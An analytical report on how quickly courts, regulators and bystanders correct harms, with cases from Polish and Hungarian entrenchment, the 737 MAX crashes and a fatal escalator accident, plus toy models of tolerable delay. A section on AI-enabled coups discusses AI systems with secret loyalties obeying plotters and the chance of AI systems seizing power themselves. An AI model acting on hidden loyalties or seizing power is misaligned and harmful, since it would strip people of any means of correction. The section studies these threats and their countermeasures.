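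Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US authorities have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The FTC has appealed the Meta ruling, and the D.C. Circuit has scheduled that argument for January 2027 too.

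## Political power that controls its own correction

Voters, courts and journalists normally correct a government that abuses its power, and some governments use that power to weaken all three. A government with a large enough majority can choose the judges who hear its appeals and rewrite the law they apply, which Google cannot do when it appeals a ruling.

### What counts as entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment, in the most general sense, as political change becoming harder than it otherwise would or should be. In *Entrenchment* (2019), the sociologist Paul Starr similarly describes efforts to bring about change in ways that opponents will find difficult to undo.

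A party is entrenched if it would stay in power even after most voters stopped preferring it, which is hard to know until that happens. A long time in office is not enough to show entrenchment. If a party keeps winning because most voters still prefer it, the system is working as it should.

Levinson and Sachs describe two standards for judging whether an arrangement has become too hard to change. The first is whether changing it takes more than a simple majority, and the second is whether changing it is harder than creating it was. If 51 of 100 legislators pass a law that only 67 can repeal, they have entrenched it by both standards. The US Constitution is entrenched by the first standard but perhaps not by the second, because adopting it also took far more than a bare majority.

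Politicians can entrench themselves without touching the rules on voting or lawmaking. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which mostly help Democrats win elections, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, and they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between it and ordinary politics. They also point out that entrenchment can be valuable, since constitutions entrench rights so that a temporary majority cannot abolish them.

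For discussing correction, it is more useful to define entrenchment narrowly, as power arranged so that the ordinary means of removing it no longer work or are much harder to use. *The Eternal Power Elite*, Wolfe's review of Starr's book, describes the normal alternative, in which the losers of a vote know that they can organize and win the next one.

### How the harm slows its own correction

Political entrenchment damages the institutions that would have corrected it, so the correction lag grows as the harm proceeds. An oil spill, by contrast, does not slow down the court that orders the clean-up.

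Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, has 15 judges whom parliament elects for nine years. If their terms end at regular intervals, five seats become vacant every three years, and a party in power can lawfully choose eight judges, a majority, in just under five years. Suppose every judge it picks is loyal and a case takes two years. If someone challenges an unlawful act on the government's first day, only three or four loyalists are on the court when it rules, and the government loses. The government wins if the same challenge comes four years later, because loyalists hold ten seats by the time of the judgment.

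Suppose the party loses power after eight years, and its successors appoint independent judges as seats open. Those judges will not have a majority until late in the thirteenth year. The wait for a fair ruling has grown from two years to almost nine.

Rulers who want to entrench themselves typically take four steps, though not always in this order:

1. **Appointments:** They put loyal people in charge of courts, prosecutors and auditors. Complaints against the government then stall at the decision stage, but voters can still remove it.
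2. **Electoral rules:** They redraw districts, give the largest party extra seats or require a two-thirds vote to change important laws. Their opponents need more votes to win, and may find that they cannot change much when they do.
3. **Control of information:** They turn public broadcasters into mouthpieces, help friendly owners buy private media and investigate the journalists who are left. This slows detection and attribution, because voters do not hear about an abuse or blame someone else for it.
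4. **Control of force:** They make sure that the police, the intelligence services and the army will obey them even against the law. They can then ignore a court ruling or a lost election, so nobody can execute a correction.

Domestic courts may stop working as a check at the first step. Correction from outside the government, by voters or foreign courts, becomes slower and weaker over the first three steps but usually stops only at the fourth. A foreign court has no police of its own, and an election removes a government only if the people with guns accept the result. Rulers can end outside correction earlier by banning every serious opponent or inventing the vote count, but they will probably need force to get away with it.

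### Annulled elections in Austria and Romania

Courts that are still independent can correct even a national election within months. In May 2016 Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer in the runoff for Austria's presidency by about 31,000 votes. On July 1 the Constitutional Court annulled the result because officials in several districts had broken the rules on opening and counting postal votes. It found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the count, but the irregularities affected more than 77,000 votes. Faulty glue on the postal envelopes delayed the rerun until December, when Van der Bellen won again by a larger margin.

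The correction came a little over six months after the first runoff. Austria had no elected president from July until the following January, so the three presiding officers of the lower house of parliament, including Hofer, shared the president's duties. The delay did little lasting damage, partly because nobody in government had tried to rig the election or keep the winner out.

Romania's case was harder. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. The president then declassified intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad had already started voting. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025.

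Romanians got a new vote within six months, but Georgescu's supporters did not regain the chance to elect him. If the evidence of manipulation was sound, the court prevented a harm that would have been much harder to correct after he took office, but if it was weak, the court removed a leading candidate from a democratic election. A government trying to entrench itself would want the same power, which is a good reason to require strong public evidence before anyone uses it.

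### Repairing Poland's courts

The nationalist Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, reached the first step, appointments, within weeks. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*, explains that the outgoing parliament rushed through five appointments to the tribunal just before PiS took office. PiS refused to recognize any of them and elected five judges of its own, although the tribunal ruled that three of the earlier appointments were lawful. PiS argued that it was undoing its opponents' attempt to entrench themselves. By the end of 2016, a PiS nominee was president of the tribunal.

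In 2017 and 2018 PiS also changed the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, so that politicians rather than judges chose most of its members. Around 3,000 judges have been appointed through the new council, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that the council was no longer independent. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the tribunal did not meet the requirements for an independent court, according to Fakti.bg's *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament* (2026).

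Voters removed PiS from government in the 2023 election, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. But the president can veto laws. President Karol Nawrocki, a PiS ally, blocked a reform of the judicial council in February 2026, and Tusk lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him (Deutschlandfunk, *Polnischer Präsident Nawrocki stoppt Reform für Unabhängigkeit der Justiz*, 2026). Two months later, an OKO.press opinion piece, *Koalicja musi wprowadzić 4 sędziów do TK*, complained that the government had carried out practically none of the most important European rulings on the courts.

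The tribunal has been no easier to repair. By September 2026 parliament had elected eight new judges, but Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, so the government had them take the oath in parliament. In *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, Jaraczewski (2026) calls the president's role largely ceremonial. PiS says the judges cannot take office without the president's participation.

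On October 30 the new judges entered the building under state escort. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy for a month, and called a general assembly. The quorum was two-thirds, which would have been ten of 15 members, and only eight attended. Her supporters argued that the two suspensions and the exclusion of one irregular judge left 12 eligible members, so eight was exactly enough.

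Even people who wanted the tribunal repaired disagreed about its change of leadership. iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení* (2026) reports that former presidents of the tribunal supported the change, while the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called its legal basis doubtful. In November the tribunal's disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski for 12 months, according to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026). Three judges heard the case. His allies do not accept that the new leadership is lawful, so the decision is unlikely to settle the dispute.

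Three years after the election, most of the damage to the courts remained. On November 30 President Nawrocki vetoed a bill to settle the status of the 3,000 judges and their rulings, objecting that it would "divide judges into better and worse" (Notes From Poland). News the same day included more appointments of disputed judges to important Supreme Court posts. *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (OKO.press, 2026) argues that these appointments completed the control of the court by the president's allies.

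Delay makes the problem harder to fix, whoever is right about the judges. They decide more cases every month, and people divorce, sell houses and go to prison based on the rulings. Cancelling all the rulings would harm many people who did nothing wrong, but keeping them would leave some people bound by rulings against them from a court that European judges do not consider independent.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

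Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party went further than PiS because it won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, enough to change the constitution. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), an article in a small newsletter, describes how Fidesz wrote a new constitution and filled the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media regulator with loyalists, many serving terms of nine or twelve years. Parliament could remove key officials only by a two-thirds vote, according to Charter 97's *Венгрия без Орбана* (2026), a Russian-language copy of a Deutsche Welle analysis. Fidesz also gained control of public broadcasting, and owners friendly to the party combined about 500 private outlets into one group.

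An early outside attempt to correct the Hungarian government was too slow. In 2011 the government lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which removed hundreds of senior judges at once. The EU's highest court found this unlawful in 2012 and Hungary reversed the rule in 2013, but this did not restore the earlier courts. Global Rift notes that the government had already reshaped them.

By 2022 the European Parliament no longer considered Hungary a full democracy. But on April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the national list vote, with turnout of about 79%. Orbán conceded the same night. He had taken the first three steps, but either could not or would not use force to stay in office.

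Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. A strictly proportional system would have given it about 106, enough to form a government but 27 short of the number needed to change the constitution. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law in 2011 to give the winner extra seats, which helped Orbán entrench himself and later helped his opponents undo his work. Sadurski (2026) observes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the 2026 result was almost a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz got 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

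On July 13, three months after the election, they used their majority in parliament to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. The age limit removed the court's president, Péter Polt, a long-standing ally of Orbán. Charter 97 reports that the changes also restored the court's original powers and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote. By then parliament had voted to abolish an office that investigated journalists and civil groups, and the chief prosecutor had resigned under pressure.

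The process took 16 years from the start of Orbán's rule, though only a few months once he lost. Global Rift quotes the think tank Chatham House as warning that Fidesz is still embedded in local networks, institutions and the media. Investigators are still trying to trace about €1.4 billion that allegedly disappeared from the central bank. Nobody can rerun the elections that Fidesz won on unfair terms, or restore the careers of the judges it forced out.

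Magyar's methods are controversial too. Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union objected that parliament should have impeached Sulyok instead of rewriting the constitution (Fakti.bg, *Orban warned of a direct path to tyranny in Hungary*, 2026). The July amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years, counting past terms, which affects the opposition most because many of its politicians have served longer. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals dangerous but necessary.

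Impeachment would have set a safer precedent, but it might have let a constitutional court full of Orbán's appointees decide whether Sulyok stayed in office. Magyar has repaired much more in months than Tusk has in years, largely because he has the votes. But he can now use the same majority to entrench Tisza, and Hungarians may not find out whether he has done so until they vote in 2030.

### AI-enabled coups

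Many people had to cooperate for Hungary to change direction. Orbán conceded, and the tax authority blocked transfers abroad of assets linked to him. Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own term, according to Antena 3's *Construit să dureze la nesfârșit, desființat în câteva luni*, a Romanian report of a Euronews analysis. If enough soldiers and officials refuse to obey a ruler who has lost, he has to leave.

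Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Today, even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group or even one person might seize power and keep it without other people's support. Davidson et al. think the people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies or projects that build the most capable AI, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

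The argument depends on three premises:

- AI systems become better than the best human experts at tasks that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and can replace enough soldiers and officials.
- The systems obey the plotters, either openly or because someone has built in a secret loyalty that nobody else has detected.
- Nobody else has comparable systems in time to resist.

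If all three hold, the plotters could take the fourth step, control of force, without winning over the people who would normally carry it out. A general who doubts that his troops would fire on a crowd has a reason not to give the order, and obedient machines would remove that reason. The correction lag could then last indefinitely, since voters and judges would have nobody to enforce their decisions.

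The weakest premise seems to be that the AI systems would obey the plotters. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use humans to control them. After the Hugging Face break-in, a plotter would know that this is a considerable risk. But everyone else would lose power whether the plotters or the AI systems ended up with it.

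Rivalry within the group is another obstacle. Two people who seize power together each have reason to fear that the other controls the AI systems, and a sole ruler must trust whoever maintains them. To strengthen such obstacles before anyone attempts a coup, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check systems for secret loyalties and share access with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Foreign states may also have advanced AI, though they might prefer bargaining with a new dictator to fighting one.

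### Could a regime last for millions of years?

A coup does not have to be permanent, because dictators die and their successors often want something different. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could make a regime last far longer. They think AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years.

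Human institutions change partly because each generation learns its values imperfectly from the last. Digital records can avoid this through error correction. If each copy of a regime's founding values has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, a single copy has an even chance of surviving intact for 69 years. If the regime keeps several copies, compares them every year and repairs any that differ from the majority, the values survive until more than half the copies are corrupted in the same year.

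| Copies | Chance that a majority fail in one year | Years until failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | About 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | About 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | About 2 million |

This works only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the software that compares them, or an attacker who can reach them all, could change every copy. Preserving a text also does not settle what it means. Officials who swear to protect the nation can disagree about almost everything else, and AI systems would have to apply their instructions to unforeseen situations. Finnveden and colleagues need the systems to keep interpreting the instructions as the founders would have wanted, which is a much stronger requirement than accurate storage.

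The regime would also have to be safe from outsiders. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines values as locked in when a single AI-based authority at the top of the world order holds them and they do not change. If several powers compete, a state that keeps following its founders' instructions may lose to one that adapts. Competition might still end in one side's victory or in an agreement to set up a common authority, but a coup in one country falls far short of either outcome.

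Some people who take lock-in seriously have found the case for it thin. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy", and he could cite only informal notes by Riedel to support it. Later work by Finnveden and colleagues is far more detailed, but a claim about millions of years still cannot be tested.

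Predictions of permanence also have a poor record. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years, and few people in 1985 expected the Soviet Union to be gone by 1992. Sadurski writes that Orbán's rule had an "aura of inevitability" until the election dispelled it. A defender of the lock-in argument can reply that these regimes fell because of military defeat, disloyal officials or voters, and that a worldwide regime run by AI might face none of these threats. The reply is fair, but it assumes that such a regime would have the capabilities that are in dispute.

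But a regime can prevent the people who live under it from correcting it within their lifetimes without lasting a million years. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with human soldiers and officials, and most people born there since have never known another government.

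## How soon a correction must arrive

If the Kim family lost power tomorrow, it would be too late for everyone who has already died under its rule, but it could still transform the lives of North Koreans who are children today. In the hospital case, somebody noticed the misread test in 2013, too late to preserve the claimant's ability to bear a child. Many corrections have a deadline like this, and often nobody knows when it is until it has passed. Courts and agencies rarely plan their work around such deadlines. They take as long as they need to gather evidence, hear both sides and decide, which may be weeks for a disputed election or years for a monopoly.

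### The argument in four premises

The case for judging a correction by the speed of the harm runs as follows:

1. A correction can restore only what is still reversible when it takes effect.
2. The reversible part shrinks over time, at a speed that depends on the harm.
3. The tolerable lag, meaning the longest correction lag that keeps the irreversible part of a harm within a stated limit, therefore depends on the harm and not on how long an institution usually takes.
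4. If the actual lag is longer than that, something other than later correction has to keep the irreversible loss within the limit.

How soon a correction must arrive depends on how quickly the mistake causes irreversible harm. Suppose a power company mistakenly disconnects two customers on a freezing January night and reconnects both two days later. One owns an empty holiday cottage and never notices. The other grows orchids in a heated greenhouse, and the plants die within six hours. To save the orchids, the company would have had to reconnect the greenhouse at least 42 hours sooner.

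The claim that a correction can restore only what is still reversible is close to true by definition, but it matters less when money is a good substitute for what the victim lost. If the grower only wanted to sell the orchids, the company can pay her their price with interest, and paying next year is almost as good as paying next week. But if she had spent twenty years breeding a variety that nobody else has, only a quick reconnection could have saved it.

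The reversible part of a harm tends to shrink over time, but there are exceptions. In the 1980s, for example, hospitals infected many patients with hepatitis C through contaminated blood. Doctors could rarely cure the infection at the time, but since the mid-2010s a course of tablets has cured nearly everyone who takes it, so the infection became more reversible for patients who lived long enough. Relying on such exceptions would be unwise, because nobody could have promised those patients a cure, and many died before it arrived.

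A slow court isn't necessarily doing a bad job, since a judge may need two full years to treat both sides fairly. But even a fair and careful decision may restore nothing if the harm became irreversible in the first week.

People accept small irreversible losses every day. A late train takes ten minutes from each passenger, and hardly anyone thinks this calls for emergency powers. The argument is consistent with accepting such losses, because the tolerable lag depends on how much loss is allowed, and that limit can be generous. However, the people who choose the limit often don't bear the loss. Small losses also add up. If a badly designed website wastes ten minutes for each of a million people, they lose 19 years in total, though none of them has much reason to complain. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that existing institutions are weak at interrupting both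 small harms before they accumulate and catastrophes that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to assemble the evidence.

The argument leaves open what to do when correction takes too long. Officials could prevent the harm or contain it until someone decides the case. The threat of damages might also discourage it, though the ferry company example showed the weaknesses of this approach. It may also be possible to slow the harm enough for correction to arrive in time. Perez gives the example of railways, where no rule can change the physics of braking but regulators can limit a train's speed.

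A train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 450 metres to stop from 108 km/h. If its driver can see an obstacle only 200 metres ahead, the train will hit it even if he brakes at once. From 72 km/h, the same brakes stop the train in exactly 200 metres, so a speed limit slightly below 72 km/h gives him some time to react.

### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

David Collingridge made a closely related argument about new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He thought people cannot predict a technology's social consequences while it is new and easy to change. By the time they discover the bad ones, he wrote, the technology is often so much "part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely difficult to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). He called this the dilemma of control.

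Correction gets harder with time partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A city could have discouraged cars in 1900 with a few rules about streets. By 1980 it would also have had to change its suburbs, supermarkets and bus routes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology also form around it and resist controls, even after everyone knows which controls would help.

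Collingridge advised people to choose options that they could easily correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can eliminate quickly. He also cared about error response time, roughly the time people need to fix a mistake once they know about it.

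Suppose a country expects to need more electricity. It can spend ten years building one huge power station, or build ten small ones, one a year. If demand stops growing after three years and it chose small stations, it can stop with three working ones. If it chose the huge one, it has a third of a power station, which produces nothing, and must either abandon it or spend seven more years finishing something it doesn't need.

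Following the advice could mean missing out on cheaper electricity, which the huge station might have produced if the forecast had been right. Some of the best decisions are also irreversible. Nobody can undo a vaccination, but refusing every vaccine for that reason would be a mistake.

Error response time runs from the discovery of a mistake, whereas correction lag runs from the start of the harm. In the hospital case, an immediate response in 2013 would still have come five years into the harm. Whether a response is fast enough also depends on the mistake. Six months might be quick for an oversized power station but far too slow for a poisoned well.

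### Three models of the deadline

Three simple models can give rough estimates of the tolerable lag. They are original to this report, and their numbers are invented.

**Steady loss** is the simplest case. The reversibility half-life, H, is the time in which half of what people could still undo at the start becomes irreversible. After a time t, the share that is still reversible is 2^(−t/H), so the irreversible share is 1 − 2^(−t/H). If q is the largest irreversible share that people will tolerate, then setting the two equal and solving for t gives

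tolerable lag = H × log₂(1/(1 − q)).

With a limit of 10%, the tolerable lag is about 15% of the half-life. This is 3.6 months for a half-life of two years and 9 minutes for a half-life of one hour.

| Reversibility half-life | Lag if 1% may become irreversible | Lag if 10% may | Lag if 50% may |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 52 seconds | 9 minutes | 1 hour |
| One day | 21 minutes | 3.6 hours | 1 day |
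| 30 days | 10 hours | 4.6 days | 30 days |
| Two years | 11 days | 3.6 months | 2 years |

The half-life usually matters more than the limit. If the half-life is two years, 35% of a harm is still reversible when a court rules after three years, and 59% is if the court works twice as fast. But if the half-life is one hour, nothing is reversible in either case, so speeding up the court would not restore anything to the victim.

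Some harms have a half-life of practically zero. An explosion kills people at once, so the tolerable lag is also zero, and no institution can act that fast. Perez makes a similar point about AI systems that control physical equipment, where a command to stop may arrive only seconds late and still prevent none of the harm. The model implies that only prevention can avert such a harm, though a correction may still be in time for the next one. If a badly designed road crossing kills a pedestrian instantly, the council can't help her, but it can rebuild the crossing before the design kills someone else.

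**Growing harm** behaves differently, because the total loss increases while people investigate. Suppose a fraud has taken $10,000 by the time it starts to spread, the total doubles every hour, and the thieves move the money where nobody can recover it. After t hours the loss is

$10,000 × 2^t,

which reaches $10 million in about ten hours. For the first half of that time the fraud looks modest. After five hours the loss is only $320,000, and a bank might reasonably leave it for the morning shift. Half of the $10 million disappears in the last hour.

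Raising the limit on the loss a bank can tolerate adds little time. Going from $10 million to $1 billion would add less than seven hours, and cutting the initial loss from $10,000 to $1,000 would add just over three. But if the bank could make the loss double every two hours instead of every hour, for example by limiting how often new accounts can send money, a $10,000 loss would take about twenty hours to reach $10 million. Real frauds slow down when the thieves run out of victims, so the model applies only to the early stages.

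**A tipping point** makes the deadline abrupt. Suppose a dominant company unlawfully excludes a small rival that has enough cash to survive for exactly one year. A correction saves the rival if it arrives before then and does nothing for it afterwards. Suppose also that correction lags average three years and follow an exponential distribution, in which short lags are common and a few are very long. The share of corrections that take more than a year is then

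e^(−1/3) ≈ 72%.

Halving the average lag to 18 months would still leave 51% of corrections too late. Reducing that share to 10% would require an average lag of about five months. These estimates are probably optimistic about courts, because an exponential distribution includes cases that finish within days, and hardly any competition cases do.

These calculations assume that somebody knows the half-life or the date of the tipping point. With a new kind of harm, usually nobody does, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. But not knowing how fast the harm becomes irreversible does not justify acting at the institution's usual pace. If officials think a harm is equally likely to have a half-life of one hour or two years, and want the irreversible share to average no more than 10%, they have about 19 minutes to act. If they think the one-hour half-life has only a one in ten chance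 of being right, they have a little over eight hours. That is still much closer to the 9 minutes they would have if the half-life were known to be one hour than to the 3.6 months they would have if it were known to be two years.

Responding slowly to a fast-moving harm is far worse than responding quickly to a slow-moving one, at least when a quick response takes little effort. It often takes a lot, and officials who treated every complaint as a possible emergency would soon be unable to deal with real ones. They could begin with complaints that resemble past fast-moving harms, but that would help less with a harm unlike any they have seen before.

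### The second Boeing 737 MAX crash

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed 132 days later, on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board (Clifford Law Offices, 2025, court filing). Tyree (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit* that a faulty automated flight-control system caused both crashes and that Boeing had hidden the system from pilots.

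Any correction made after the first crash was too late for the people on that flight. To save the people on the second flight, a correction had to arrive before it took off. That deadline was a tipping point, like the day the small rival runs out of cash, except that nobody knew the date. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, three days after the second crash. This was too late for the 157 people killed in that crash, but in time to protect anyone who would have died in a later one. Tyree reports that the grounding lasted 20 months.

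He also reports an FAA prediction that the system could cause 15 crashes over 30 years, or one every two years on average. If crashes happen at random, the next one can come at any time, so regulators could not count on having two years to design and test a careful repair. At that rate, there was about one chance in six of another crash within 132 days. To keep the chance below 1%, regulators would have had to act within about a week. This calculation is rough because the number of aircraft in service was changing.

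A regulator that moves so fast will make more mistakes. In the first days after the Lion Air crash, investigators could not yet know whether the cause was the design, the maintenance or something peculiar to that flight. If regulators grounded the aircraft type involved in every unexplained crash, they would strand many passengers for nothing, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. Even a justified grounding hurts people who did nothing wrong. Tyree describes a lawsuit by the union for Southwest Airlines pilots, who lost wages when the airline cut their hours.

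These are good reasons to think carefully before grounding an aircraft, but they don't give regulators more time to act. If regulators need four months to be sure about a design that might cause another fatal crash within a week, they must choose between acting on weaker evidence and accepting some risk of that crash.

The legal response took much longer than the grounding:

- **2021:** The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA, but held off on prosecution in return for a payment and a promise to improve its compliance with fraud laws.
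- **January 2024:** A panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement was due to expire.
- **May 2024:** The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.
- **May 2025:** The department proposed a new deal without a guilty plea.
- **November 2025:** O'Connor dismissed the charge, as the department had asked.
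- **March 2026:** A federal appeals court refused to revive the case, according to WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).
- **May 2026:** The same court declined to rehear it, as Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported.

In August 2026, more than seven years after the Ethiopian flight crashed, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on board, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. It was the third federal jury to consider damages for that crash.

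Under the 2025 deal, Boeing agreed to put another $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, pay a new fine of $243.6 million and spend $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The fund is divided equally among the 346 victims, at about $1.28 million each. If Boeing had paid the same amount in April 2019, the families would have had financial help much sooner but would still have lost their relatives.

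Delay may have mattered more for what the families wanted from the criminal case. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second crash, said he did not think there could be meaningful accountability without a trial (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). But Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal to settle the case and that dozens more did not oppose it.

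The families who objected to the 2021 agreement also had trouble timing their challenge. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court called it premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. Cassell is not neutral, and the judges did not accept that prosecutors had violated the families' rights. But his complaint illustrates how hard it can be to see in advance when a legal challenge will become too late.

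Only action before the first crash could have saved the people on that flight, since the grounding and the prosecution came later. Cassell argues that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth about the aircraft, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. The FAA did review the design before airlines flew it, but it relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed. Requiring approval beforehand, rather than correcting mistakes afterward, therefore doesn't help much if the company seeking approval can mislead the regulator.

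### The stop button at Davis station

In the 737 MAX case, an institution acted slowly against a deadline that nobody could see. In the death of Steven McCluskey, dozens of steps of legal procedure were irrelevant because a device within reach could have ended the danger in a second.

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the button. A Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority employee stopped the escalator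 at 5:21. By then McCluskey had no pulse, and he died ten days later.

Reports differ on when someone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* describes a passer-by calling 911 after about 18 minutes, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. Either way, the call would have been late, because someone who cannot breathe at all can suffer brain damage within about five minutes. However, nobody can say exactly when it became too late to save McCluskey.

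All four stages of correction could have been over in seconds. Passers-by could see that a man was in trouble and that the escalator was the cause, and they could have stopped it with one press, without anyone's permission. The actual lag was more than twenty minutes because none of them decided to act. Some may have thought he was drunk or asleep, or that somebody else had already called for help. Perez notes that such inaction is unusual, citing research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who watched security footage of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. An accident differs from a fight, but the finding suggests that most people are not indifferent to a stranger in trouble.

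In two later cases people did use the button. In June passers-by stopped another escalator in the area after it caught a person's loose clothing, and firefighters and MBTA officials freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that on July 31 a woman's clothing got caught on the escalator that had trapped McCluskey. The person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

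These cases show that ordinary riders can stop an escalator in time when they choose to. They don't prove that the button would have saved McCluskey, since neither report mentions clothing around anyone's throat. Publicity about his death may have made people more willing to press the button, but two cases are too few to tell.

If anyone can stop an escalator, someone may press the button for no good reason, and a sudden stop can injure other riders. Perez treats stopping needlessly and failing to stop when needed as opposite failures of the same device. Tolerating some needless stops seems sensible for an escalator, since the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe.

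An emergency stop button that depends on bystanders still needs a backup. Infobae reports that the MBTA's inspector had started work at 4:45 that morning and was doing the station's opening checks when McCluskey fell. His mother asked why no staff were watching the escalators. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant, said the MBTA had failed in its legal duty to take the greatest possible care of its passengers. The MBTA called the death a terrible accident and said its staff respond swiftly to all emergencies. In May the district attorney's office was still investigating.

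The danger was also familiar, because Davis station escalators had caught someone's shoe in September 2008 and a commuter's trouser leg in February 2015, according to Cambridge Day's *Man falls down Davis Square escalator, cutting head, requiring trip to hospital*. The MBTA therefore had years to make such accidents less likely, or to station someone near the escalators whenever they were running.

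## AI-run organizations that act faster than courts and regulators

An organization run by AI agents might make a harm irreversible sooner, leaving less time to correct it. The escalator at Davis station repeated one action for 22 minutes before somebody stopped it. In that time, AI agents could sign thousands of contracts, move money and cancel services without passers-by seeing any of it. Correcting the harm might also take longer, because nobody can quickly work out who is responsible or enforce a decision against them.

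Suppose a harm stays reversible for 20 days and a correction takes 10. If AI agents shorten the reversible period to 10 days or stretch the correction to 20, the correction arrives only just in time. If they do both, it arrives 10 days late.

### How agents could use up the time

If an insurer wrongly marked 100,000 home policies for cancellation, fifty clerks who each cancelled 100 a day would need 20 working days to get through them. Some of the first customers would call to complain, and if a manager stopped the work at the end of the second day, 90,000 policies would still be in place. A thousand AI agents that each took ten seconds per policy would finish in about 17 minutes, possibly overnight, before any customer had read the cancellation email.

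When people make a mistake slowly, the first victims can raise the alarm in time to protect the rest. Agents that work in parallel and through the night remove much of this protection. Using a thousand copies of the same agent makes this worse because they are likely to overlook the same problem, whereas at least one of fifty clerks would probably ask why so many policies were on the list.

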